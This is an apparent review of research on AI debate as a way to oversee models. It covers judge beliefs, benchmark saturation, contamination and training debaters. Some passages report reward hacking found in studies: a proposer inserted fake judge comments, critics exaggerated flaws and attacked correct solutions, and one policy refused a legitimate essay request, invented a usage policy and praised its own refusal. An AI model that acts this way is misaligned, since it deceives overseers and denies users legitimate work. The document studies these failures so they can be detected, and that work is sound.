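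The theory is still changing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues work on the corrected condition, which is equivalent to an existing measure called fractional block sensitivity. Experimenters who label arguments as stable should therefore keep the full arguments so they can relabel them if the definition changes again.

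### False answers that the judge already believes

A dishonest debater can also win with a simple argument if the judge is already inclined to believe it. To study this, experimenters need questions that have a definite answer but that many people get wrong. Carro and colleagues point out that these requirements are hard to meet together, because people hold their strongest beliefs on subjects such as politics, where there is often no agreed answer.

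Carro and colleagues chose topics that had objectively verifiable answers, that ordinary people could form some belief about, and that resembled those on which people might need help overseeing AI. Besides supersonic flight, the ten topics include quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each topic has ten subtopics.

Each question has two levels. At the general level, a judge chooses between a true and a false statement about the whole topic, such as whether people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. At the specific level, the judge chooses between two statements, each of which fits one of the general statements. The first is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The second is that the country paid for research into such flights but gave up because they were not viable. Someone who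 thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will find the second more plausible.

Carro and colleagues used the general question to recruit roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs. Across the human experiments, before seeing any arguments, 67% of judges chose the specific statement that matched their general belief. A false belief therefore gave the dishonest debater a moderate advantage.

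The answer key is less reliable than the design. The researchers took the true statements from specialist sources, but no expert in the field checked the pairs. One of the general statements labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A judge who takes "organ" to mean a working heart or kidney could reasonably reject it, and the researchers would then count that as a false belief.

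### What happened to the judges' beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. The rise in accuracy after debate was measured in 92 of them, who each read one debate and answered the same question before and after. Another 80 questioned a single consultant.

Part of the rise could have been luck, because people who start below 50% will tend to improve if they just change their answers at random. The published rates make it possible to work out how many people changed their minds in each direction:

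| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After a debate, judges gave up 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones, a difference that random switching would not produce. After consultancy, judges gave up 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones, as we would expect if they tended to believe whatever the consultant said. Consultancy did not make judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 for debate.

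Judges who started with a false general belief were still at a disadvantage after debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Accuracy among judges with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%. The two groups corrected their wrong answers at almost the same rate (13 of 36 and 6 of 18), so the false belief seems to have hurt mainly by causing more wrong answers before the debate. The groups are too small to show whether it also made judges harder to persuade.

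Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on a different subtopic of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the first question. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether a debate corrected the general belief or only the particular claim.

Combining several judges helped more. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before debate and 63% after it, or 46% and 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with each other did not raise people's accuracy any further. Voting can cancel out errors that differ between judges, but not a false belief that most of them share.

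### Model judges and induced beliefs

Carro and colleagues also tried to give model judges false beliefs by describing them in the judges' instructions. Most model judges knew the topics well and already scored about 80% on average without such instructions.

When the judge's instructions contained the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Debate made those two judges more likely to choose the false statement, even though one debater was arguing against it.

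Such results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they change their minds. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stays with the false statement may have given more weight to the first instruction. False beliefs the model already holds would be a better test, and experimenters can find them by asking a model each question many times and keeping the questions it consistently gets wrong. They would have to check the answer key especially carefully, since this method also picks out faulty questions.

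A shared error can persist in panels of identical models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge who held the correct view after the debate gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge who held the wrong view. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, but each judge in those panels also had a different personal background, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

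### Controversial claims about health and climate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used subjects on which people hold stronger beliefs. It compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, using judges with mainstream and sceptical views. The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset whose labels experts verified against scientific journal articles. A language model filtered the claims for difficulty, and the researchers made the final selection by hand. The experiments with model judges also used claims about climate change.

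Debate beat consultancy in this study, but accuracy improved less than in the study by Carro and colleagues, whose participants started out less accurate. The comparison cannot show whether strong beliefs are harder to correct, because the two studies used different questions and debaters. Carro and colleagues also showed each person only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence later verdicts.

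The COVID-19 claims have expert-checked labels and test beliefs that people care about, but almost everyone has read about the pandemic, so some judges will know the answers. The topics that Carro and colleagues chose are less familiar, so judges depend more on the debate, but their beliefs may be little more than first guesses. A dataset that included both kinds of topic, with labels of equal quality, could test whether the strength of a judge's belief affects the result of a debate. Experimenters would need to record each judge's answer and confidence before the debate, and report separately how many wrong answers judges corrected and how many right answers they abandoned.

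### Do these questions misrepresent ordinary use?

A judge's accuracy on questions chosen to defeat it doesn't indicate how accurate it would be in normal use. If obfuscated arguments are possible on only 1% of the questions people ask, a procedure could fail on all of those and still be very useful. Buhl and colleagues build their case for debate around settings where a few mistakes do little damage, so the relevant measure is the average error rate.

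That reasoning fails if the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. Training rewards whatever wins, so a rare tactic can become common. Suppose a debater defending false answers uses obfuscation in 1% of its arguments and wins 60% of the time with it, compared with 20% for its other arguments. If each round of training makes the debater imitate its winning arguments, its odds of using obfuscation triple each time. After five rounds, it uses obfuscation in about 71% of its arguments. The judge's accuracy falls from 80% to about 52%, although the questions and the judge are the same.

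The opponent also learns during training and may find an answer to obfuscation, so it matters whether an argument merely confuses current opponents or contains a flaw that no efficient search can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to produce obfuscation in some settings, since it emerged without prompting in experiments with human debaters. Those experiments are only indirect evidence about models, but critic models have also learned to sway the judge during training.

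Training may also favour the wrong answer without anyone building an obfuscated argument. Recchia and colleagues describe a model that recognises the right answer from learned patterns but cannot explain its choice. If a wrong answer is easier to defend, debate may reward the model for giving that instead. They expect this pressure to grow on harder questions, where models are less certain and judges rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting arguments that are fluent or confirm their existing beliefs.

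Experimenters can measure average accuracy with a random sample of the intended questions, and vulnerability with a separate set of difficult questions that shows which tactics defeat the judge. They should report the two results separately, because a combined average would depend mainly on how many difficult questions they included. In a training experiment, they should also rerun both sets at intervals, because the debater's tactics may change enough to make the first average obsolete.

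## Difficulty, saturation and datasets for training debaters

A dataset's headroom is the gap between a model's current accuracy and the best accuracy it could reach. A dataset with almost no headroom is saturated. In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer, the critic and the judge each have their own headroom, because solving a problem, criticising a solution and deciding whether to believe the criticism are different tasks. If any of the three roles has little headroom, an experiment may find no benefit from debate even though debate would help on harder questions.

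### Headroom for the proposer, the critic and the judge

| Role | How to measure its headroom | What saturation can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Compare its accuracy with that of a copy trained on the answer key | Better answers after debate training |
| Critic | Compare how well it classifies solutions before and after training on the key | The benefit of training the critic |
| Judge | Score its verdicts on solutions that come without a critique | The benefit of a critic or an extra round |

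Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in their 2026 training experiments that an effect can be missed when the judge already performs well. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to write and criticise solutions to maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In preliminary tests, letting the proposer reply to the critic did not help, because the judge's verdicts already stayed reliable with a single critique. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, verdicts stayed more reliable when the proposer could reply, and were least reliable when there was no critic.

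They also trained the critic separately, using the answer key and keeping the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic therefore had unused ability, but had trouble getting the judge to accept what it found. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict, which harder problems would not fix.

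Headroom is also not enough by itself, since Elasky and colleagues found gains only where the critic classified solutions better than the judge did.

### Why easily scored datasets fill up

Experimenters and the companies that develop models both want questions that are easy to score reliably. The companies train on such questions and use them to measure progress, so the datasets that are easiest to use in a debate experiment tend to leave models the least room to improve.

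GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on it in February 2026, according to Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast*, and the best score on Vals AI's archived results page is only about a point higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By July, GPT-5.6 had passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-2 and the older ARC-AGI-1, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

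Competition mathematics benchmarks have also become saturated. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported in January 2026 that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had dropped problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, from its main index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both as legacy tests, along with GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, a selection from MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. Even much harder mathematics leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and by November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked at least four newer models above it.

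Some newer tests are not yet saturated. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports 84.0% on RiemannBench and 71.3% on HLE-Diamond, two tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. If ARC-AGI-2 is a guide, models could saturate these tests within months.

Published scores only roughly indicate how much room a model has to improve in a particular experiment. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself, well below its published score. Smaller models may have plenty to learn from a dataset that the best models have saturated, but an experiment with small models doesn't settle whether debate would help with the systems that most need oversight.

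### Contamination and how to test for it

A dataset is contaminated when a model's training data included its questions or answers. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. A proposer that has memorized the answers has less room to improve. If it has memorized them only weakly, training may strengthen its recall, which would look like better reasoning. A critic can tell that a solution is wrong by comparing it with a memorized answer, without finding the flaw. A judge that has memorized the answers can pick the correct one without the debate.

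Dividing a dataset into training and test questions does not prevent this, because the model may have seen both parts before the experiment began. Experimenters can look for contamination in several ways:

- Give the model the first half of a question and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text. If it fails, it may still remember the answer.
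- Change a number so that the correct answer changes. A model that keeps giving the original answer is probably recalling it.
- Compare accuracy on published questions with accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

The last test works only if the two sets are equally hard. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 published problems and 65% on 200 new ones. The new problems may be harder, but that is an unlikely explanation if an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 50% on both. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so detecting milder contamination would take more problems.

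New questions are scarce when people have to write them. The AIME, for example, has only 30 new problems a year. Private collections can be larger, but outsiders can't test them for contamination or repeat experiments on the same data. This applies to the proprietary collection of AIME-like problems that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used.

### Three ways of finding headroom

Three projects in 2026 dealt with saturation differently. One trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on public problems from MATH. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used harder private problems, and they discuss the first project as concurrent work with a similar design. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, picked questions that its main debater model usually got wrong, and used repeated sampling instead of training.

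| | MATH experiment | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The two hardest of MATH's five levels | Private problems similar to the AIME's | 28 from LiveCodeBench, miniF2F and ARC-AGI-1 |
| Source of headroom | Reasoning limited to 768 tokens | Difficult problems | Low solve rates |
| Main debater model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
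| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among many samples |
| Cost | About $250 per run of 100 steps | No price published | About $500 per question |

Qwen3-30B-A3B had nearly saturated MATH, both at solving the problems and at judging solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is why the other team had to limit the model's reasoning. Such a limit lowers the starting score, but some of the later improvement may come from the model learning to reason more briefly, which is weak evidence about debate.

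With the weaker Llama judge, debate training improved the proposer more than consultancy did, but less than training on the answer key. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, it classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the methods' results no longer differed clearly. These results come from a single random seed, so they can't show how much results vary between runs.

Arcadia Alignment wanted to study debate training on a stronger model without paying to train it. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions, the critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer wrote 20 replies to each critique. The judge gave a probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side drew several samples at random and used the one that served it best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N solutions, the chance that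 it is the best of n draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Drawing more solutions serves as a proxy for more training because it makes the judge's favourite more likely to be selected. With 50 solutions, the chance rises from 2% with one draw to 18% with ten.

The results differed by dataset. On ARC-AGI-1, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On LiveCodeBench, the same selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, a failure called judge hacking. Adding a critic countered this on LiveCodeBench and on miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F.

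The researchers also gave a lone proposer as much extra reasoning as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra reasoning helped more on miniF2F. These differences between subjects are uncertain because there were so few questions. Only ten came from LiveCodeBench, so one question going from never solved to always solved would move that benchmark's average by 10 points.

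The design needs about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these cost about $500, plus $3 for judging, so the 28 questions cost about $14,000 in total. Another round with 20 samples would multiply the number of calls by almost 20, so the method suits short debates on a few questions.

### How a withheld key exposed judge hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the reference answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run. Neither the debaters nor the judge saw them. The debaters' rewards came from the judge, which read each transcript eight times. For example, if it accepted the solution in six of the eight readings, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

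Debate was compared with a baseline in which the judge rewarded the proposer without hearing from a critic. In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. Without the answer key, the rising reward would have looked like progress. The proposer had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

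Held-out questions alone would not have exposed the problem, because the reward rose on those too. A trick that fools the judge on one problem often works on others, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the judge-trained proposer lost less of its reward on unfamiliar problems than a proposer trained on the answer key. They conclude that hacking the judge generalises more easily than solving problems. An experiment therefore needs both held-out questions and a scorer that plays no part in the reward.

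With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.74%, compared with 72.63% for the baseline. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.30%, which serves as an estimate of the best this model could do. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the whole gap is less than five points. The 77.30% comes from a single training run, and its published 95% interval extends down to 75.85%. If the true value were 75.85%, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If it were equally far above 77.30%, debate would have recovered 34%. Differences between training runs could widen this range.

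The 45% figure also comes from comparing each method at its peak accuracy, which the researchers could identify only by using the answer key. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training the baseline and might continue until its accuracy had fallen. Debate kept most of its accuracy as training continued, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider this more important than the two-point difference between the peaks.

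*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that a small number of wrong verdicts by a judge can lead to a large error in what a model learns.

### Why critiques needed word limits

The critic can hack the judge too. Without length limits, its arguments grew until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues write in their post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. They solved this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced through instructions and a penalty for going over. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

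Even with length limits, critics wrote in capital letters and told the judge that an error was catastrophic, and instructions did not prevent this. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. A length limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. A suitable dataset should therefore contain many errors that a critic can demonstrate in about a hundred words and some that take longer, so that experimenters can measure how often the limit prevents critics from explaining real errors.

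In the MATH experiment, the critic learned to criticize every solution harshly. In longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer and then reversed its position in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The Llama judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. If a judge rejects nearly everything but is slightly less harsh towards correct solutions, the proposer can still learn from the difference. The improvement may not last through longer training. Carro and colleagues describe preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

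Labelling only final answers also makes the judge's task harder than necessary. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed, so when a critic finds a false step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right. A dataset that also labels individual steps would let the judge rule on the disputed step.

An answer key for solutions also can't show whether a critique is true. Arcadia Alignment published two critiques of a program that calculates how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point of a network. Both critiques use the example of a centre point joined to two end points. The first step from the centre reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average, so the correct answer is five. The program's formula gives six. One critique also calculated six, so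 it failed to refute the program, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The other critique claimed the answer was four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false calculation, and training would have rewarded the critic for it.

### Whether the critic needs training as well

The two projects that used stronger models reached different conclusions about how much the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic often helped, but that choosing its most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. A critic that only followed its instructions was enough on most questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that proposers trained against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic must train too.

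Saturation could explain part of the disagreement between the two projects. Arcadia Alignment notes that selecting solutions after adding a critic or a reply sometimes brought accuracy close to its ceiling, leaving little room for a better critic to improve it. Its method also selects samples separately for each question, whereas in real training a proposer can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others, and a fixed critic can't adapt. The two projects also used different models as fixed critics.

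A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests another explanation, that extra critiques may help mainly by making the judge less erratic. Averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a lot, but choosing the most damaging critique helped only on LiveCodeBench when the proposer could reply. To settle this, researchers would need to train proposers against fixed and learning critics on the same questions, with enough headroom for either to win.

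### How many questions training takes

Training debaters requires a much larger dataset than testing a judge. The MATH experiment used 64 questions per step, so a 100-step run without repeats would need 6,400 questions. With Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions, each would appear about 230 times, and the proposer could learn the answers or the judge's reaction to each one.

The test set must also be large. Suppose debate improves accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, as it did in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment, and exactly one of two trained proposers is correct on 15% of questions. With one attempt per question, reliably detecting the improvement would take about 2,700 held-out questions. GPQA is far too small, with 448 questions in total.

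Experimenters should also use separate sets of questions to choose the best training checkpoint and to report its accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than the model's true accuracy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the same validation questions to choose and report their peak scores, though they reduced the problem by averaging over neighbouring training steps.

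A larger set of questions cannot substitute for more training runs, because two runs with the same data can turn out differently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the debate runs differed in word limit or prompt.

The need for repeated runs is a good reason to prefer questions with short transcripts. In the MATH experiment, a four-turn debate took up to about 4,500 generated tokens, including private reasoning, and each step involved 512 debates. Comparing four set-ups with three runs each would cost about $3,000, or about $30,000 if the questions, solutions and arguments were all ten times longer. A problem stated in one sentence can still be too hard for the proposer. But cutting the proposer's reasoning short to save money, or to create headroom, changes what it can learn.

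### Choosing questions by solve rate

The proposer learns most about correctness from questions it solves only some of the time. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question (eight in the MATH experiment) and reinforce those with the highest reward. If every attempt is wrong, the rewards differ only because some wrong solutions convince the judge better, so training favours persuasion. If every attempt is right, accuracy on that question cannot improve.

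| Solve rate | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |

Arcadia Alignment kept questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts (the thresholds were more than 5% and at most 60%). Questions with a wrong answer key tend to be among those a model fails, so requiring the model to reach the listed answer at least once also helps to exclude them.

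However, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's solve rate, and filtering on that estimate makes the kept questions look harder than they are. Suppose a dataset has 900 questions with a true solve rate of 80% and 100 with a true rate of 30%. The filter would keep about 51 of the easy questions, on which the model was unlucky, and about 88 of the hard ones. The model's average on the kept questions would be 36% during screening but 48% on a new set of attempts. An experimenter who used the screening score as the starting point would report a 12-point improvement even without any training. Remeasuring the starting accuracy with new attempts removes this error. Arcadia Alignment's comparisons avoid it because they apply different amounts of selection to the same pool of solutions.

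Filtering on one model's failures also makes the dataset's difficulty specific to that model. Questions that are hard for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be easy for another debater or for the judge, and ranking models on them would be unfair to the model used for filtering. The filter also selects for mistakes this model tends to make. If the same model is the proposer, a critic that is a copy of it may be especially likely to miss these mistakes. Debate would then look less useful than it is with an independent critic.

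Arcadia Alignment repeated the analysis on 30 randomly chosen questions to check whether its filter had shaped the results. The general pattern held, although replies helped more on ARC-AGI-1. This suggests that the 60% limit didn't produce the pattern, but the questions were drawn only from those that Sonnet 4.6 had both solved and failed at least once in 50 attempts.

Leaving out the other questions makes the average benefit look larger. If debate adds 10 points on the eligible questions, and these make up 30% of a dataset, the gain over the whole dataset is 3 points, as long as accuracy on the rest stays the same. In Arcadia Alignment's method it has to stay the same, because choosing among 50 wrong solutions can't produce a right one. Real training can change it, because a proposer may learn to solve problems it had always failed or start to fail ones it had always solved. Experimenters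 can therefore train on questions of medium difficulty, but they should test on a random sample that includes the easiest and the hardest.

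## Tasks without an answer key

Researchers ultimately want to use debate on tasks such as advising a scientist which project to pursue, designing an experiment or deciding whether a policy is fair. Kenton and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy in their 2026 post on debate training. They point out that even coding is partly fuzzy, because a good program should pass its tests and also be easy to maintain.

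### Why results from mathematics and code may not carry over

Debaters who disagree about a proof can narrow the dispute to one step that the judge can check. But if two debaters recommend different projects for a student's next year, they may agree about the costs and earlier results and still disagree about how much a small chance of an important discovery is worth. More rounds of debate won't let the judge settle that by calculation. Both projects may also be good, in which case neither debater is lying.

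Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has a realistic way to learn the true answer or a widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Most questions in ethics are of this kind. They compared ten pairs of models, with and without extended reasoning, on judging arguments about such questions. The reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually only slightly. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not generalise, but they did not vary the training to test this.

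Elasky and colleagues recommend screening a task by measuring whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge. This measurement also requires an answer key, so experimenters without one need a substitute.

### The verdict of a stronger model

Kenton and colleagues suggest training small debaters with a small judge, then measuring the results with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. This requires few resources and works for any question, but it assumes that arguments that mislead the small judge won't also mislead the more powerful one.

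Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can fail, in an experiment without debate. Their "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to reward three small models (the "policies", in reinforcement learning terms) for their answers. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, while others scored immediately.

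| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the gold standard (Krippendorff's alpha) | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell by the end of training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 0.90 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement | 0.86 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

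The apparent success in the last row may be misleading. Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 policy trained with a similar 4B judge and found the same trick in all of them. In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The model refused, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick continued to fool the gold-standard judge even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe it.

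The policy also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the experiment. The Arena-Hard test uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the test's harder requests, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on them. The two policies built on other base models did worse on Arena-Hard.

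The judges in the table agreed with the gold standard about equally often before they supplied any rewards, so this agreement would not have predicted which policies the gold standard would later score highly. The smaller judges may have picked up the gold standard's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Keeping the scoring model out of training, as Kenton and colleagues propose, would prevent that, but the GPT-4.1 result suggests that this may not be enough. A debate opponent could have told the judge that the usage policy was invented, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. Having people read a random sample of answers is an easy way to catch tricks this crude, but it would work less well against subtle ones.

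A consensus of several strong models can't replace a missing answer key if the models share the same errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 14 model judges with human raters on a community-health dataset and reported that the human ratings were not close to any model's. But few people had rated the same items, so the comparison can't show how closely people agreed with each other.

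### Expert ratings

Experts can rate arguments or proposals, and experimenters can then test whether the judge's preferences match the experts'. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness, how central the attacked claim is and how successfully it is attacked, and then gave an overall score.

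One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what someone believes, so three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique says that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and the same three raters gave it between 0.95 and 1.

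Cooper and colleagues argue that people can agree about whether an argument is good while disagreeing about its conclusion. To test this, four people rated 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views of the conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Three large disagreements remained, over how to read a text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether a text had already allowed for the objection.

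One researcher rated 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques, and most have no second rating. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising the style. Even with perfect ratings, the dataset would show whether judges choose good arguments but not whether they reach correct conclusions, because a good argument can support a false conclusion.

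Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark uses only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs.

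Choosing pairs this way makes the key more reliable but probably removes the close decisions where researchers most need advice. The dataset is also small for a debate experiment. If debate changed whether the judge was right on 15% of the pairs, accuracy would have to rise by at least about 11 points for the experiment to detect the gain reliably. If 77% is roughly the ceiling, that means debate would have to close almost two thirds of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers.

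Agreement can be much lower than this. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated managerial advice, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was only 0.158. Averaging more raters helps. If r is the average correlation between two raters, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k raters is

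kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When individual ratings correlate at r = 0.158, the reliability of a panel's average rating is 0.27 for two members and 0.75 for 16. A large panel can therefore supply a fairly stable answer key even when its members rarely agree, but that key may still reflect a mistake they share. Ratings of persuasiveness are similarly noisy. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the same pair of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive 56% of the time.

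Existing expert reviews cost less than new ratings. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labels them with the reviewers' soundness scores. But the reviewers had read the finished papers, so a low score may reflect poor execution of a sound plan.

Ratings can also fail to predict results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier work in which experts rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

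### Outcomes known only later

For some questions, the answer becomes available after the debate. For example, two debaters can argue over which of two methods will work better, and researchers can score the judge's verdict once someone has tested both methods. They don't have to wait if the results already exist and the models have not seen them.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built such a dataset from conference papers. A model extracted pairs of competing methods from each paper and described them without giving the results. Each pair's label records which method won on more of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method dates from after the main model's training cutoff. Student annotators corrected mistakes, such as treating a high score as good on a measure where lower is better. Over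 four rounds of checks, the share of labels they found wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

Experts found the task very hard. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs, but the difference is only seven pairs, so it could be due to chance. The system's 77% on the full test set is stronger evidence that it learned something. It also scored 63.6% in a test based on 35 unpublished ideas, which are too few to give a precise estimate.

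This system might still make a poor debater, because a debate judge needs a sound argument. Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, but training it to write out its reasoning before predicting left its accuracy at about 48%. A model can apparently learn which method tends to win without learning to argue soundly for it.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards. Published results leave out most ideas that researchers tried and abandoned, and benchmark scores don't show whether a project was worth doing. *TastyBench* tries to measure a project's value by how quickly its paper gains citations, but its authors suspect this measure is flawed.

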